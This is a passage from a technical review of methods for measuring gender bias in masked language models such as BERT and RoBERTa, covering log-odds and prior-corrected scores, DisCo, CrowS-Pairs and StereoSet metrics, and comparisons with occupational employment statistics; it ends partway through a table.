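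Results from a single film industry can mislead, as the word "prostitute" shows. It dropped out of the top ten words for women in newer Bollywood films but entered the top ten in newer Hollywood films. Its probability in Hollywood rose from at most 2.1%, the tenth word's probability for the old films, to 6.5% for the new ones.

Khadilkar and colleagues summarised each list by averaging the valence of its ten words. Valence is a rating of how pleasant people find a word, on a scale the researchers give as 1 to 10. "Happy" is rated 8.47 and "sad" 2.10.

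| Films | Women, 1950–69 | Women, 2000–20 | Men, 1950–69 | Men, 2000–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bollywood | 4.64 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Hollywood | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.78 |

The averages rose for both sexes in both industries, and most for women in Bollywood. But a more pleasant list can be just as stereotyped. For example, replacing "slave" with "nurse" would raise the women's average, even though nursing is a job that people associate with women. The researchers avoided comparing women's averages with men's because the lists include the words "woman" and "man", which have ratings of 7.09 and 5.42.

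The old Bollywood list for women includes woman, man, bachelor and widow. None of these is an occupation, which points to a weakness in the test sentence. "Should be" also expresses a norm, whereas films mostly show people who have a job. The subtitles of old Hindi films may be later translations, which would mix the language of two periods.

The published numbers also need some caution. "Lawyer" appears twice in the old Bollywood list for men, which can't happen in a top-k list because each token has only one probability. The preprint, *Gender Bias, Social Bias and Representation* (2021), has eleven words per list instead of ten, yet it reports the same ten averages as the journal version, so they are unlikely to be exact for both. The journal also labelled the columns for new films "old", which a correction, *Gender bias, social bias, and representation in Bollywood and Hollywood* (2022),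 fixed.

### Counting shared and distinctive words

Parra (2024), in *UnMASKed*, counted the words that a model predicted for both sexes. The test used 30 pairs of sentences, such as "He is a [MASK] teacher" and "She is a [MASK] teacher", with ten each for adjectives, adverbs and verbs. Parra took the top five words for each sentence and discarded those of the wrong type, such as a noun where the sentence called for an adjective. The "he" and "she" versions could therefore share at most 150 words.

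BERT's predictions for men and women had 77 words in common, and RoBERTa's had 76. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had 60. The multilingual counterparts of these three models, trained on text in about 100 languages, had 61, 37 and 40 respectively. Parra found the multilingual models' predictions more balanced on the whole, although their low overlap might suggest that they separate men and women more sharply. Discarded words probably explain part of the low counts. The multilingual RoBERTa, called XLM-RoBERTa, had no shared adverbs because it failed to produce suitable ones for both sexes.

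A model can predict the same word after both pronouns but with very different probabilities. BERT gave "led" about twice the probability after "he" as after "she", and the gap for "edited" was nearly as large. "Brilliant" was associated more with women in RoBERTa and more with men in XLM-RoBERTa. These examples are useful for finding words to study further, but they are weak evidence of a general pattern because there were only ten sentence pairs per word type and no significance test.

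A measure called DisCo, short for Discovery of Correlations, adds a significance test to the comparison of lists. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, designed it to imitate the spot checks that people make by hand. They used it partly to evaluate Zari, their debiased version of BERT. It works in four steps:

1. The tester fills the first slot of a template such as "[PERSON] studied [BLANK] at college" with many male and female names, or with phrases such as "the poetess".
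2. For each name or phrase, the model fills the blank, and the tester keeps its top three words.
3. For each of those words, a chi-squared test checks whether it appears equally often for male and female entries.
4. The score is the number of words with a significant difference, averaged over 14 templates.

Suppose a tester uses 100 female and 100 male names, and "art" reaches the top three for 30 of the women and 15 of the men. If gender made no difference, the expected number would be 22.5 in each group, with 77.5 names lacking the word. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences from these expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

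χ² = 2 × 7.5²/22.5 + 2 × 7.5²/77.5 ≈ 6.5

For a single test at the usual 5% level, any value above 3.84 is significant, so "art" would be significant. But a tester who checks many words will find some differences by chance, so Webster and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 tests, the threshold is about 12.1, and "art" would no longer be significant. A split of 40 to 15, which gives about 15.7, would be.

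| Model | DisCo with nouns such as "the poetess" | DisCo with first names |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| BERT, larger | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| ALBERT, smaller | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| ALBERT, larger | 0.0 | 3.1 |

When Webster and colleagues grouped the names and nouns at random instead of by gender, the score was never above 0.1. This is good evidence that the higher scores reflect gender and not chance. The words that regularly differed by gender included the subjects of study "art" and "music" and the activities "play", "cook" and "read".

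Like other tests that leave the role blank, DisCo can find words that nobody listed in advance, but its score does not show which sex a word favours or how strongly. A word that ranks first for everyone adds nothing to the score, even if its probability is 60% for women and 20% for men, and a word that always ranks fourth is not counted. The larger ALBERT's score of 0.0 for nouns therefore does not prove that the model is neutral, and it scored 3.1 for names. A longer list of names or nouns also makes smaller differences statistically significant, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

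### When "he" comes first

The tester can instead hide the gender word, as in "[MASK] is an engineer", where "he" comes first in the top-k list. Parra's larger experiment shows why this ranking doesn't establish that the model links engineers with men.

Parra wrote 700 sentences with a hidden pronoun, 100 for each of seven fields of work, and labelled each field in advance as stereotypically male or female. For each sentence, Parra compared the total probability of "he", "him" and "his" with that of "she", "her" and "hers".

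The results below use Vargha and Delaney's A, the probability that a male total picked at random from a field is higher than a female total picked at random from the same field. A value of 1 means every male total is higher than every female total, 0 means the reverse, and 0.5 means neither group tends to be higher.

| Field | Parra's label | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT, multilingual | DistilBERT, multilingual | XLM-RoBERTa |
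|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | male | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Finance | male | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Sports | male | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Health and wellbeing | male | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Service management | female | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Art and design | female | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
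| Fashion | female | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

BERT favoured male pronouns in six of the seven fields, including two that Parra labelled female, yet Parra concludes that all six models follow gender stereotypes. A model that favoured "he" in every sentence would match four of the seven labels. BERT matched five, and multilingual BERT, which favoured male pronouns in all seven fields, matched four. The labels are also debatable, since many people would call health and wellbeing a female field.

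The differences between fields are better evidence that a model associates gender with particular kinds of work. In BERT, A falls from 1.00 for science and technology to 0.16 for fashion, and a general preference for "he" can't explain that drop.

Parra also reports that multilingual models were closer to 0.5 in two thirds of the comparisons, and takes this as a sign of less bias. That may be right, but A describes a whole field, so it could be 0.5 even if a model strongly preferred "he" for half the jobs and "she" for the other half. A also ignores how strong each preference is, so small but consistent preferences can produce a value near 1.

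Parra's test statistics never exceed 1,830, the maximum for 60 pairs of totals, while 100 pairs could reach 5,050, so some sentences may be missing from the results. Parra also lists the pronouns only in lower case. In RoBERTa, which distinguishes capitals, a search for only lower-case "he" would miss most of the relevant probability at the start of a sentence.

The most probable word can be misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives "he" a probability of 50% and "she" 25% in "[MASK] is a librarian", but gives them 60% and 10% for a typical job. "He" comes first in both cases, but it is twice as probable as "she" for the librarian and six times as probable for the typical job. The model therefore links librarians with women more than it does people in a typical job.

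The top word still matters for a writing aid that inserts the most probable pronoun, because users will see "he" for the librarian whatever the reason. But "he" ranking first is evidence that the model associates it with the role only if its lead over "she" is larger than for other roles, or larger than when the role is also masked.

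## Turning probabilities into a bias score

A bias score summarizes such comparisons of "he" and "she" in one number. Most published scores are logarithms of probability ratios, and they differ mainly in the baseline the tester subtracts.

### Raw log odds

The simplest score compares "he" with "she" in the same blank:

raw log odds = ln P(he | role) − ln P(she | role) = ln [P(he | role) / P(she | role)]

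P(he | role) is the probability of "he" when the role is visible, and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of zero means that the two words are equally probable. A positive score means that "he" is more probable, and a negative score means that "she" is. At a score of 0.69, "he" is twice as probable as "she". At 1.39 it is four times as probable, and at 2.30 it is ten times as probable.

The score depends only on the ratio, so it is 1.39 whether the probabilities are 40% and 10% or 4% and 1%. Subtracting one percentage from the other would give 30 points in the first case and 3 in the second.

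Logarithms also let equal and opposite preferences cancel out when averaged. If one template favours "he" four to one and another favours "she" four to one, the average log odds are zero. The average of the ratios (4 and 0.25) is about 2.1, which wrongly suggests a preference for "he".

### Subtracting the prior

Raw log odds include the effect of word frequency, which Kurita and colleagues remove in four steps:

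1. Write a sentence with a gender word and a role, such as "he is a nurse".
2. Hide the gender word and record its probability in "[MASK] is a nurse".
3. Hide the role as well and record the probability of the same gender word in the first blank of "[MASK] is a [MASK]". This is the prior probability.
4. Divide the probability from step 2 by the one from step 3 and take the logarithm.

The result shows how much the role raises or lowers the probability of that word. The tester repeats the steps for "she" and subtracts:

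prior-corrected score = ln [P(he | role) / P(he | hidden)] − ln [P(she | role) / P(she | hidden)]

Rearranging the terms gives the log odds with the role visible minus the log odds with the role hidden:

prior-corrected score = ln [P(he | role) / P(she | role)] − ln [P(he | hidden) / P(she | hidden)]

The following probabilities are invented:

| Sentence | he | she | he : she | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
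| [MASK] is a nurse | 45% | 40% | 1.125 | 0.12 |
| [MASK] is a [MASK] | 40% | 8% | 5 | 1.61 |

The prior-corrected score is 0.12 − 1.61, or about −1.49. "He" is the top word, yet the score points to women, because the word "nurse" cuts the lead of "he" from five to one to almost nothing. Raising e to the power of −1.49 gives 0.225, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is less than a quarter of what it was with the role hidden. (The four steps also give 0.12 for "he" and 1.61 for "she", but only because 40% happens to appear twice in the table. With other figures the intermediate numbers would differ, and the final score would still be the same by either route.)

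The raw score of 0.12 matters for a writing aid, which would suggest "he" for this nurse. The corrected score of −1.49 matters for judging whether the model associates nursing with women. Neither score shows whether that association is stronger than the real share of women among nurses would justify. Readers can calculate both scores if the tester publishes all four probabilities.

The correction is easy to misread for one gender alone. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, apply the same procedure to words such as "son" and "mother", and interpret a positive value as a sign that the profession raised the word's probability. In the invented example the value is positive for both pronouns, since "he" rises from 40% to 45% and "she" from 8% to 40%. Both rise because the first blank could also hold "it" or "this" when the profession is hidden, and revealing "nurse"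 makes a person much more likely. A positive value for "he" is therefore no evidence that the model links nursing with men, and a tester has to compare the values for the two genders to find such a link.

### When the hidden-role sentence is a poor baseline

The prior looks like a neutral measure of word frequency, but it has social content of its own. If a model's predictions were fully consistent with one another, the prior would be a weighted average over every word r that could fill the second blank:

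P(he | hidden) = Σ_r P(r | hidden) × P(he | r)

BERT predicts each blank separately, so its predictions need not follow this rule exactly, but the formula still shows what goes into the baseline. If the model gives high probability to male-dominated jobs in the second blank, the prior already contains part of the stereotype, and the correction subtracts it. The corrected score can reveal differences between jobs, but not a preference for men that applies equally to all of them. For example, if a model favoured "he" five to one for every job and also when the job was hidden, every job would have a corrected score of zero, although a writing aid based on the model would always suggest "he".

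The hidden-role sentence may also have too little to do with people. Kurita and colleagues tested adjectives for character in the template "TARGET is ATTRIBUTE", with "he" and "she" as the targets. BERT associated 80.0% of 234 positive traits and 78.9% of 292 negative ones more strongly with "he", which they interpreted as a strong preference for male pronouns. But a stereotype about character should affect good and bad traits differently, or at least affect some traits more than others. The similar shift in both lists suggests a shared cause. It may come from the baseline, because "[MASK] is [MASK]" also fits sentences about weather, places and prices, so its ratio of "he" to "she" may be a poor guide to sentences that describe a person. Or the training text may describe men's characters more often. Comparing the traits with each other would remove the common shift, whatever its cause.

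Long role names also change the baseline. Bartl and colleagues mask each token of a profession separately, so "My son is a medical records technician" becomes "My [MASK] is a [MASK] [MASK] [MASK]". This hides half of the eight tokens, counting the full stop, whereas BERT's training hid or replaced only a small share of each passage. A one-token job such as "nurse" has fewer blanks, and "engineer" leaves "an" in the sentence instead of "a", so each may have a different prior. A difference between two jobs may therefore come partly from their baselines. The tester can check this by printing the prior log odds for one, two and three role blanks, with both articles.

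It is often unclear which words to hide in a sentence about household duties. If the tester hides only "children" in "[MASK] looks after the children every afternoon", the words "looks after" remain, and the correction subtracts any general link between women and caring. Hiding the whole phrase turns the sentence into a row of blanks. A matched sentence about looking after the dog is a better baseline, because its meaning is clear and the tester can state exactly what the comparison removes.

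Very low probabilities are also a problem because a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% changes the logarithm by 0.69, as much as a rise from 20% to 40%. This is another reason for Kurita and colleagues' choice of common gender words.

### Bao's double contrast

Bao uses a second visible phrase as the baseline instead of a hidden role. For a word w in two contexts, A and B, the log probability ratio is:

LPR(w) = ln P(w | A) − ln P(w | B)

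The tester calculates this for "men" and for "women" and subtracts. With career goals as A and family needs as B, the double contrast is:

LPR(men) − LPR(women) = ln [P(men | career) / P(women | career)] − ln [P(men | family) / P(women | family)]

In the earlier made-up example, the ratios were three to one for career goals and two to one for family needs, so the double contrast is ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41.

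This is the same subtraction as the prior correction, but with a different baseline. If the tester replaced the family phrase with masks, the result would be Kurita and colleagues' score. Bao's sentences are complete and natural, which avoids most of the problems with rows of blanks, but the score depends on both phrases. A score of 0.41 could arise because career goals raise the probability of "men" or because family needs raise the probability of "women", and the tester can't tell which from the score alone.

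To compare each of the 50 occupations with their average, Bao standardised the raw log odds within each model and template:

z(job) = [log odds of the job − mean over the 50 jobs] / standard deviation over the 50 jobs

Standardising prevents the models or templates with the widest spread from dominating an average across 12 models and four templates, but it discards the size of the differences between jobs. Suppose one model has log odds of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 for three jobs and another has −2, 0 and 2. Both get standardised scores of −1, 0 and 1, although the second model's differences are 20 times as large. Standardised scores are therefore suitable for ranking jobs or comparing them with employment statistics, but not for determining which of two models has the stronger stereotypes.

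### Effect sizes and the number 1.414

An effect size measures a difference relative to how much the values vary. Kurita and colleagues calculate it as in the embedding test, but use each word's mean corrected score. They take the difference between the average scores of two groups, such as career words and family words, and divide it by the standard deviation over all the words. This standard deviation increases with the gap between the groups, so the effect size can't exceed 2 when the groups are the same size.

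Bao divides by the observed spread in the tests of attitudes, such as the one with flowers and insects. In the tests of gender stereotypes, Bao divides by a constant instead:

d = [LPR(men) − LPR(women)] / 1.414

A standard deviation calculated from a handful of values is unreliable. With only two values, a and b, the sample standard deviation is always |a − b| / √2, so dividing their difference by it always gives 1.414 or −1.414, whether the values are 0.01 or 3 apart. Bao therefore uses a theoretical standard deviation for the log probability ratio, which is 1.414 according to a mathematical proof and a simulation.

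That number is the square root of 2, which follows from two assumptions. The first is that each probability is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its natural logarithm has a variance of 1. The second is that the two probabilities are independent, so the variance of the difference between their logarithms is 1 + 1 = 2, and the standard deviation is √2.

Neither assumption describes a language model well. Probabilities over a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens average one in 30,000, so they are far from evenly distributed between 0 and 1. Nor are they independent when the same word fills two similar sentences, because a model that gives "men" a high probability in one will usually do so in the other. The general formula for the variance is:

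Var(LPR) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Here σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two log probabilities and ρ is their correlation. If both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation is 0.9, the log probability ratio has a standard deviation of 0.45. If both are 2 and the correlation is 0.5, the ratio's standard deviation is 2. The true spread can therefore be well below or well above 1.414. Bao describes the resulting effect sizes as more conservative, which is true only where the observed spread is smaller than the constant. As Bao points out, the choice does not affect the significance tests, because dividing every value by the same number leaves their relative differences unchanged.

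The unit of an effect size matters when comparing studies. For the link between men and careers, Kurita and colleagues report an effect size of 1.13 and Bao reports 1.02. These values look similar, but one is measured in observed standard deviations over a list of words and the other in units of 1.414.

The same difficulty arises when comparing two papers that tested the same 12 models. Bao measured how much more strongly the models link Black people than Asian people with masculinity and found an effect of 0.36, using the constant. Bao and Gries, in *Intersectional Race-Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, found an effect of 0.27 for a similar comparison. They divided by the standard deviation of their log probability ratios, which also covered phrases about strength, warmth and competence. Choosing different phrases on those topics could therefore have changed the effect size for masculinity.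 The two papers also used different numbers of phrases and templates, so it is unclear what the difference between 0.36 and 0.27 means.

One practical advantage of Bao's effect sizes is that readers can undo the division. Multiplying an effect of 1.02 by 1.414 gives 1.44, and e to the power of 1.44 is about 4.2. On average, the ratio of male to female words was therefore about 4.2 times as high with the career phrases as with the family phrases. Calculating this figure requires no assumption about spread, and it would be a good number for every study to report.

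### Scoring a whole sentence

Some stereotypes involve several words at once, and a test with one blank can't cover them. A model that reads from left to right can calculate the probability of a whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words in order. Masked language models have no such order. Researchers therefore hide each token in turn, record the log probability of the correct one and add up the results. This sum is the pseudo-log-likelihood:

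PLL(S) = Σ_i ln P(w_i | all other tokens in S)

*Unmasking the Mask* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2022) illustrates such scores with "John completed his PhD in machine learning" and "Mary completed her PhD in machine learning". The example also shows why the sum is not a true sentence probability. When the tester hides either "John" or "his", the other word is still visible and reveals the gender of the hidden one. The sum therefore depends very little on whether the model expects a man or a woman to complete a PhD, but it does depend on how common "John" is among men's names and "Mary" among women's.

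Two well-known collections of test sentences use variants of this score. The crowdworkers who wrote CrowS-Pairs (2020) produced 1,508 pairs of sentences, 262 of them about gender, in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. StereoSet (2021) offers several words for the same gap. Let M be the words that differ between two sentences and U the words they share. In Kaneko and Bollegala's notation, the two scores are:

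StereoSet score = (1 / |M|) Σ_{w in M} ln P(w | U)

CrowS-Pairs score = Σ_{w in U} ln P(w | the other words in U, and M)

In the PhD sentences, the StereoSet formula hides "John" and "his" together and averages their log probabilities. Neither word can then give away the gender of the other, but a common name still has an advantage. The CrowS-Pairs formula leaves "John" and "his" visible and hides "completed", "PhD", "in", "machine" and "learning" one at a time. The name's frequency no longer counts directly, because the model doesn't predict the name. So choosing a formula again means choosing whether to hide the gender word or the role.

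The CrowS-Pairs formula hides one word at a time, which understates how surprising a whole phrase is. In a sentence about someone with a PhD in machine learning, for example, "machine" is easy to guess before "learning" regardless of who has the PhD. The formula also gives "in" the same weight as "PhD", so small changes in the probability of unimportant words can determine which sentence scores higher.

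Both collections then reduce the results to a percentage:

bias score = 100 × (pairs in which the stereotypical sentence scores higher) / (all pairs)

The score counts the pairs in which the model prefers the stereotypical sentence but ignores the size of each preference, so a difference of 0.001 counts as much as a difference of 5. A score of 50 is meant to indicate no bias, but a model would also score 50 if it had strong stereotypes in half of the pairs and equally strong opposite preferences in the other half, or if it chose at random.

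StereoSet includes a check for this last case. Besides a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical word, each item has a meaningless one. In "The chess player was [MASK]", for example, the options include "fox". A model that understands little English will often prefer the meaningless word. StereoSet's creators, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, combine the two results:

combined score = L × min(B, 100 − B) / 50

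The combined score is L × min(B, 100 − B) / 50, where L is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful word to a meaningless one, and B is the bias score. A perfect model scores 100. A model with L = 90 and B = 60 scores 90 × 40 / 50 = 72. A model with L = 72 and B = 50 also scores 72, so a capable model with stereotypes can tie with a weak model that has none. L and B are more informative when reported separately.

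No scoring formula can correct for a badly matched sentence pair. Kaneko and Bollegala cite a CrowS-Pairs item in which Kenny is late because he was shopping for "a new phone" or "a new dress". A model may score one version higher just because people mention shopping for that product more often. Only two of the six annotators labelled the pair as about gender.

### Scoring with nothing hidden

Kaneko and Bollegala propose showing the model the complete sentence and reading the probability it assigns to each word that is already there. They call the average All Unmasked Likelihood:

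AUL(S) = (1 / |S|) Σ_i ln P(w_i | S)

|S| is the number of tokens. A second version, AULA, multiplies each term by the token's average attention weight, an internal number that governs how much the model draws on that token when it processes the others. The aim is to give articles and prepositions less influence.

BERT's training discourages it from simply copying each visible word and giving it a probability of 100%. Random words sometimes replaced the originals during training, so a visible word was not always the right answer, and BERT could make better predictions by also using the context.

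Kaneko and Bollegala's first argument for the new score is that its predictions are more accurate. The model's top prediction matched one of the expected answers in only 2% to 3% of cases with StereoSet's method and 56% to 68% with the CrowS-Pairs method. With the new method, which leaves every word visible, accuracy was between 81% and over 99%. They regard scores based on inaccurate predictions as unreliable. This argument is weaker than it looks. Many words can follow "The chess player was", so the two words under test will normally rank low, and the ratio between their probabilities can still be informative. The new method's accuracy is also high largely because the model has seen the answer. When Kaneko and Bollegala shuffled the words of the CrowS-Pairs sentences, BERT's accuracy fell from 83% to 70%, which shows some use of context, but RoBERTa still recovered 81% of the words.

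Their evidence on word frequency is more persuasive. They hid every token, which left the model with little information beyond the length of the sentence. RoBERTa then scored the stereotypical sentence higher in 65% of the pairs about an advantaged group, such as "He addressed the shareholders as the CEO of the company", and in 37% of the pairs about a disadvantaged group, such as "Women are always too sensitive about things". Common words such as "he" can explain both results, since they appear in the stereotypical version of the first sentence and the non-stereotypical version of the second. With all words visible, the figures were 51% and 64%, and the gap between the groups shrank from 28 points to 13. The experiment is a good argument against scores that include the probability of the group words themselves, but a weaker one against the CrowS-Pairs formula, which keeps those words visible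 and doesn't score them.

The choice of formula has a large effect on the result. The table gives bias scores for the same CrowS-Pairs sentences, covering race, religion and seven other categories including gender:

| Model | CrowS-Pairs score | AUL | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.6 | 52.9 | 54.1 |
| RoBERTa | 65.5 | 62.4 | 59.5 |
| ALBERT | 60.4 | 53.3 | 53.1 |

Switching from the CrowS-Pairs formula to AUL reduces the distance of BERT's score from 50 by two thirds. Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that the older scores overestimate bias. To support this, they tested how well each score for BERT separated the pairs that more than three of six annotators had called biased from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, AULA reached 0.71, AUL 0.68, the CrowS-Pairs score 0.57 and the StereoSet score 0.45. These results favour the new measures only if BERT's preferences follow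 human judgements of what is a stereotype. If BERT had not learned some of those stereotypes, an accurate score would not match the annotators' judgements.

### Words made of several tokens

When the blank holds "he" or "she", a role name of several tokens is a problem only in the prior correction, where several masks must replace it. Bartl and colleagues avoided some of these cases by shortening official titles, such as "Bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks" to "bookkeeper", but the shorter names matched the employment categories less exactly.

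When the answer itself is split into several tokens, the tester has to provide one blank per token. Kaneko and Bollegala describe a case in which the software splits "hispanic" into three tokens and "asian" into two. The tester then uses "The chess player was [MASK] [MASK] [MASK]" for "hispanic" and a sentence with two blanks for "asian". The model therefore scores the two words in different sentences, and the number of blanks is itself a clue to the answer. Of the 2,106 StereoSet pairs they used, the two candidates had different numbers of tokens in 808 for BERT, 597 for RoBERTa and 616 for ALBERT.

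The tester must also decide how to combine the probabilities of a word's tokens. Suppose a one-token word has a probability of 2%, while a three-token word has 1% for its first token and 90% for each of the other two.

| Word | Sum of log probabilities | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| One token | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| Three tokens | −4.8 | −1.6 |

The short word is more probable by the sum, because each extra piece lowers a word's total. The long word is more probable by the average, which is higher for words with predictable endings, because its last two pieces are easy to guess once the first is known. Hiding all the pieces at once prevents the model from using one to guess another, but it then predicts each blank separately, and its best guesses may not form a word.

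## Occupations compared with employment statistics

Employment statistics provide an outside standard for judging a bias score. If a model favours "he" for firefighters, a tester can check whether that preference is stronger or weaker than the share of men in the job would justify. The tester must first put both figures on the same scale, and the result depends on which features of the figures they compare.

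### Putting the workforce on the same scale

Governments usually publish the percentage of women in a job, whereas most bias scores are logarithms of ratios. If m is the share of men among the workers, the conversion is:

workforce log odds = ln [m / (1 − m)]

A job with equal numbers of men and women gets zero, and a job with more men gets a positive value, just like the raw log odds for "he" and "she". The tester can then fit a straight line through the jobs:

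model log odds = a + b × workforce log odds

The offset, a, is the model's preference for "he" in a job that employs as many women as men. The slope, b, measures how strongly the model's preference changes with the actual gender balance of jobs. A model that matched the workforce exactly would have an offset of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope above 1 means the model exaggerates the differences between jobs, and a slope below 1 means it understates them.

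The table uses American employment figures for 2019 and an invented model with an offset of 1 and a slope of 0.5.

| Job | Women in the job | Men per woman | Workforce log odds | Model log odds | "he" : "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 3.3% | 29 | 3.38 | 2.69 | 15 |
| Photographer | 49.3% | 1.03 | 0.03 | 1.01 | 2.8 |
| Registered nurse | 88.9% | 0.12 | −2.08 | −0.04 | 0.96 |

The correlation between the model and the workforce is 1 because all three jobs lie on one rising line. But the model gives "he" almost three times the probability of "she" for photographers, and gives the two pronouns nearly equal probability for nurses, among whom women outnumber men eight to one. A correlation measures how well the jobs fit a line and doesn't depend on where the line starts or how steeply it rises.

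The offset has this meaning only for raw log odds, because a prior-corrected score of zero doesn't mean equal odds.

### Sixty jobs in three groups

The BEC-Pro corpus, which Bartl and colleagues built in 2020, has this comparison in its design. They took the 2019 figures of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for occupations with more than 50,000 workers and chose three groups of 20: the jobs with the highest share of women, those with the lowest, and those with a roughly even split. They put each job into five templates:

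- PERSON is a JOB.
- PERSON works as a JOB.
- PERSON applied for the position of JOB.
- PERSON, the JOB, had a good day at work.
- PERSON wants to become a JOB.

Nine male and nine female person words, such as "my son" and "my mother", filled the first slot. Combining these with 60 jobs in five templates produced 5,400 sentences. The test used the smaller, uncased version of BERT and scored each person word by the change in its log probability when the job was unmasked. A German version gave no usable result because German job titles mark gender.

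| Jobs | Share of women | Female words | Male words | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female-dominated | 88.3–98.7% | 0.50 | −0.68 | −1.18 |
| Balanced | 48.5–53.3% | −0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Male-dominated | 0.7–3.3% | −0.83 | 0.16 | 0.99 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is the average prior-corrected score. Naming a female-dominated job multiplied the typical ratio of male to female words by about 0.3, and naming a male-dominated job multiplied it by 2.7. Both changes favored the gender that holds most of those jobs.

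BERT understated the division of labour between the two extreme groups of occupations, as measured by male-to-female ratios. Women hold about 92% of the jobs in the average female-dominated occupation and 2% in the average male-dominated one, so the number of men per woman is roughly 550 times as high in the male-dominated occupation. BERT's ratio of male to female words was only about nine times as high for the male-dominated group, which corresponds to a slope of about a third on logarithmic scales.

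Only the balanced group can separate knowledge of the workforce from stereotype, because in the other two groups either one would lead a model to link plumbers with men and receptionists with women. Women hold half of the balanced jobs, which include judge, photographer, statistician and bartender, so a model that followed current employment would treat male and female words alike. Instead, naming one of these jobs lowered the probability of female words and multiplied the ratio of male to female words by about 1.5. Bartl and colleagues conclude that the default worker is culturally male unless women typically do the job.

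The score is prior-corrected, so a score of 0.40 could still mean equal odds if BERT leaned towards women when the job was hidden. Comparing the groups with each other avoids this problem, as long as the baseline is about the same for all three. BERT's score for the balanced jobs lies almost three quarters of the way from the female-dominated average to the male-dominated one. In the workforce, the balanced jobs lie a little under halfway in percentages and about two fifths of the way in log odds. BERT therefore seems to place balanced jobs too close to the male-dominated ones. However, the paper's significance tests for English concern a later retraining of the model, so they do not test this gap.

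In the balanced group, the model differs from the workforce of 2019. Old text may be as much a cause as prejudice, because a model that matched the workforce of 1960 would also differ from that of 2019.

The individual jobs also fit the employment figures less well than the averages do. Among the female-dominated jobs, the associations were very strong for "housekeeper" (89.0% women), "receptionist" (89.3%) and "secretary" (93.2%). Male and female words both scored close to zero for "dental hygienist" (96.0%) and "speech-language pathologist" (95.8%), even though these jobs have a higher share of women. This may be because their names are longer and rarer in print, or because the jobs have no popular image.

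An ambiguous job title such as "taper" can invalidate the comparison. A taper covers the joints between sheets of plasterboard, but most readers know the word as a verb meaning to narrow to a point. The official category, "Drywall installers, ceiling tile installers, and tapers", is 0.7% women, the lowest share of the 60. After Bartl and colleagues retrained the model, male and female words drew closer for the other male-dominated jobs but not for "taper", which they attribute to its ambiguity. The employment figure describes a trade and the model's score probably reflects another meaning of the word, so comparing them is meaningless. "Drywall taper" would have been safer, though it uses more tokens.

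In two of the five templates, the person doesn't have the job yet but has "applied for the position" or wants "to become" a firefighter. Those templates should be compared with the share of women among applicants or trainees, which can differ a lot from the share among workers hired over the past forty years.

### Fifty jobs and twelve models

Bao used a list of 50 occupations from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, the study in which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the embedding test. They had already measured whether each occupation's word embedding was closer to female or male words, and found a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in the job in 2015.

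The averaged scores of Bao's 12 models had a correlation of 0.74 with the 2021 figures (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.85). The older embeddings had a correlation of 0.89, a statistically significant difference. A straight line accounts for 55% of the variation between jobs for the masked models and 79% for the embeddings, the square of each correlation.

Newer models therefore did worse than an older and simpler method. One likely reason is the amount of training text, since the embeddings were trained on 840 billion tokens of web pages and BERT on 3.3 billion words. Consistent with this, RoBERTa, which was trained on news and web text as well as BERT's sources, reached 0.80 with every template, while the smaller BERT model that ignores capitalization ranged from 0.60 to 0.66. Training text can't fully explain the differences, because the first version of ALBERT was trained on the same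 sources as BERT and fell to 0.37 with one template. The embedding test was also less noisy because it averaged over eight male and eight female words, whereas each template compared a single pair.

*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compared word embeddings with official British figures for 62 occupations and found a correlation of 0.57. The correlation also depends on which occupations are listed. A high correlation is easier to get with extremes, such as roofers and midwives, than with jobs that are between 40% and 60% female, because very different jobs are easier to tell apart.

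Because Bao standardised the scores, the result doesn't show the offset or the slope, and the 12 models might still have preferred "he" for all 50 jobs. In *UnQovering Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions* (2020), one model adapted to answer questions seemed to prefer male names for every occupation, but the jobs it linked most with women were consistent with those of the other question-answering models.

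Word embeddings also did better than BERT on jobs split evenly between men and women. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), the line relating the embeddings' gender lean to American employment passed through zero, so these jobs had no measurable lean. Learning from human writing therefore does not inevitably produce the lean that BERT showed for such jobs.

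### When almost everything leans male

The offset matters most for Kurita and colleagues' percentages of items that BERT associated more strongly with "he" than with "she".

| List | Items | Template | Leaning towards "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-paid job titles | 1,000 | TARGET is ATTRIBUTE | 88.5% |
| Technology skills | 17,649 | TARGET can do ATTRIBUTE | 84.0% |
| Positive traits | 234 | TARGET is ATTRIBUTE | 80.0% |
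| Negative traits | 292 | TARGET is ATTRIBUTE | 78.9% |

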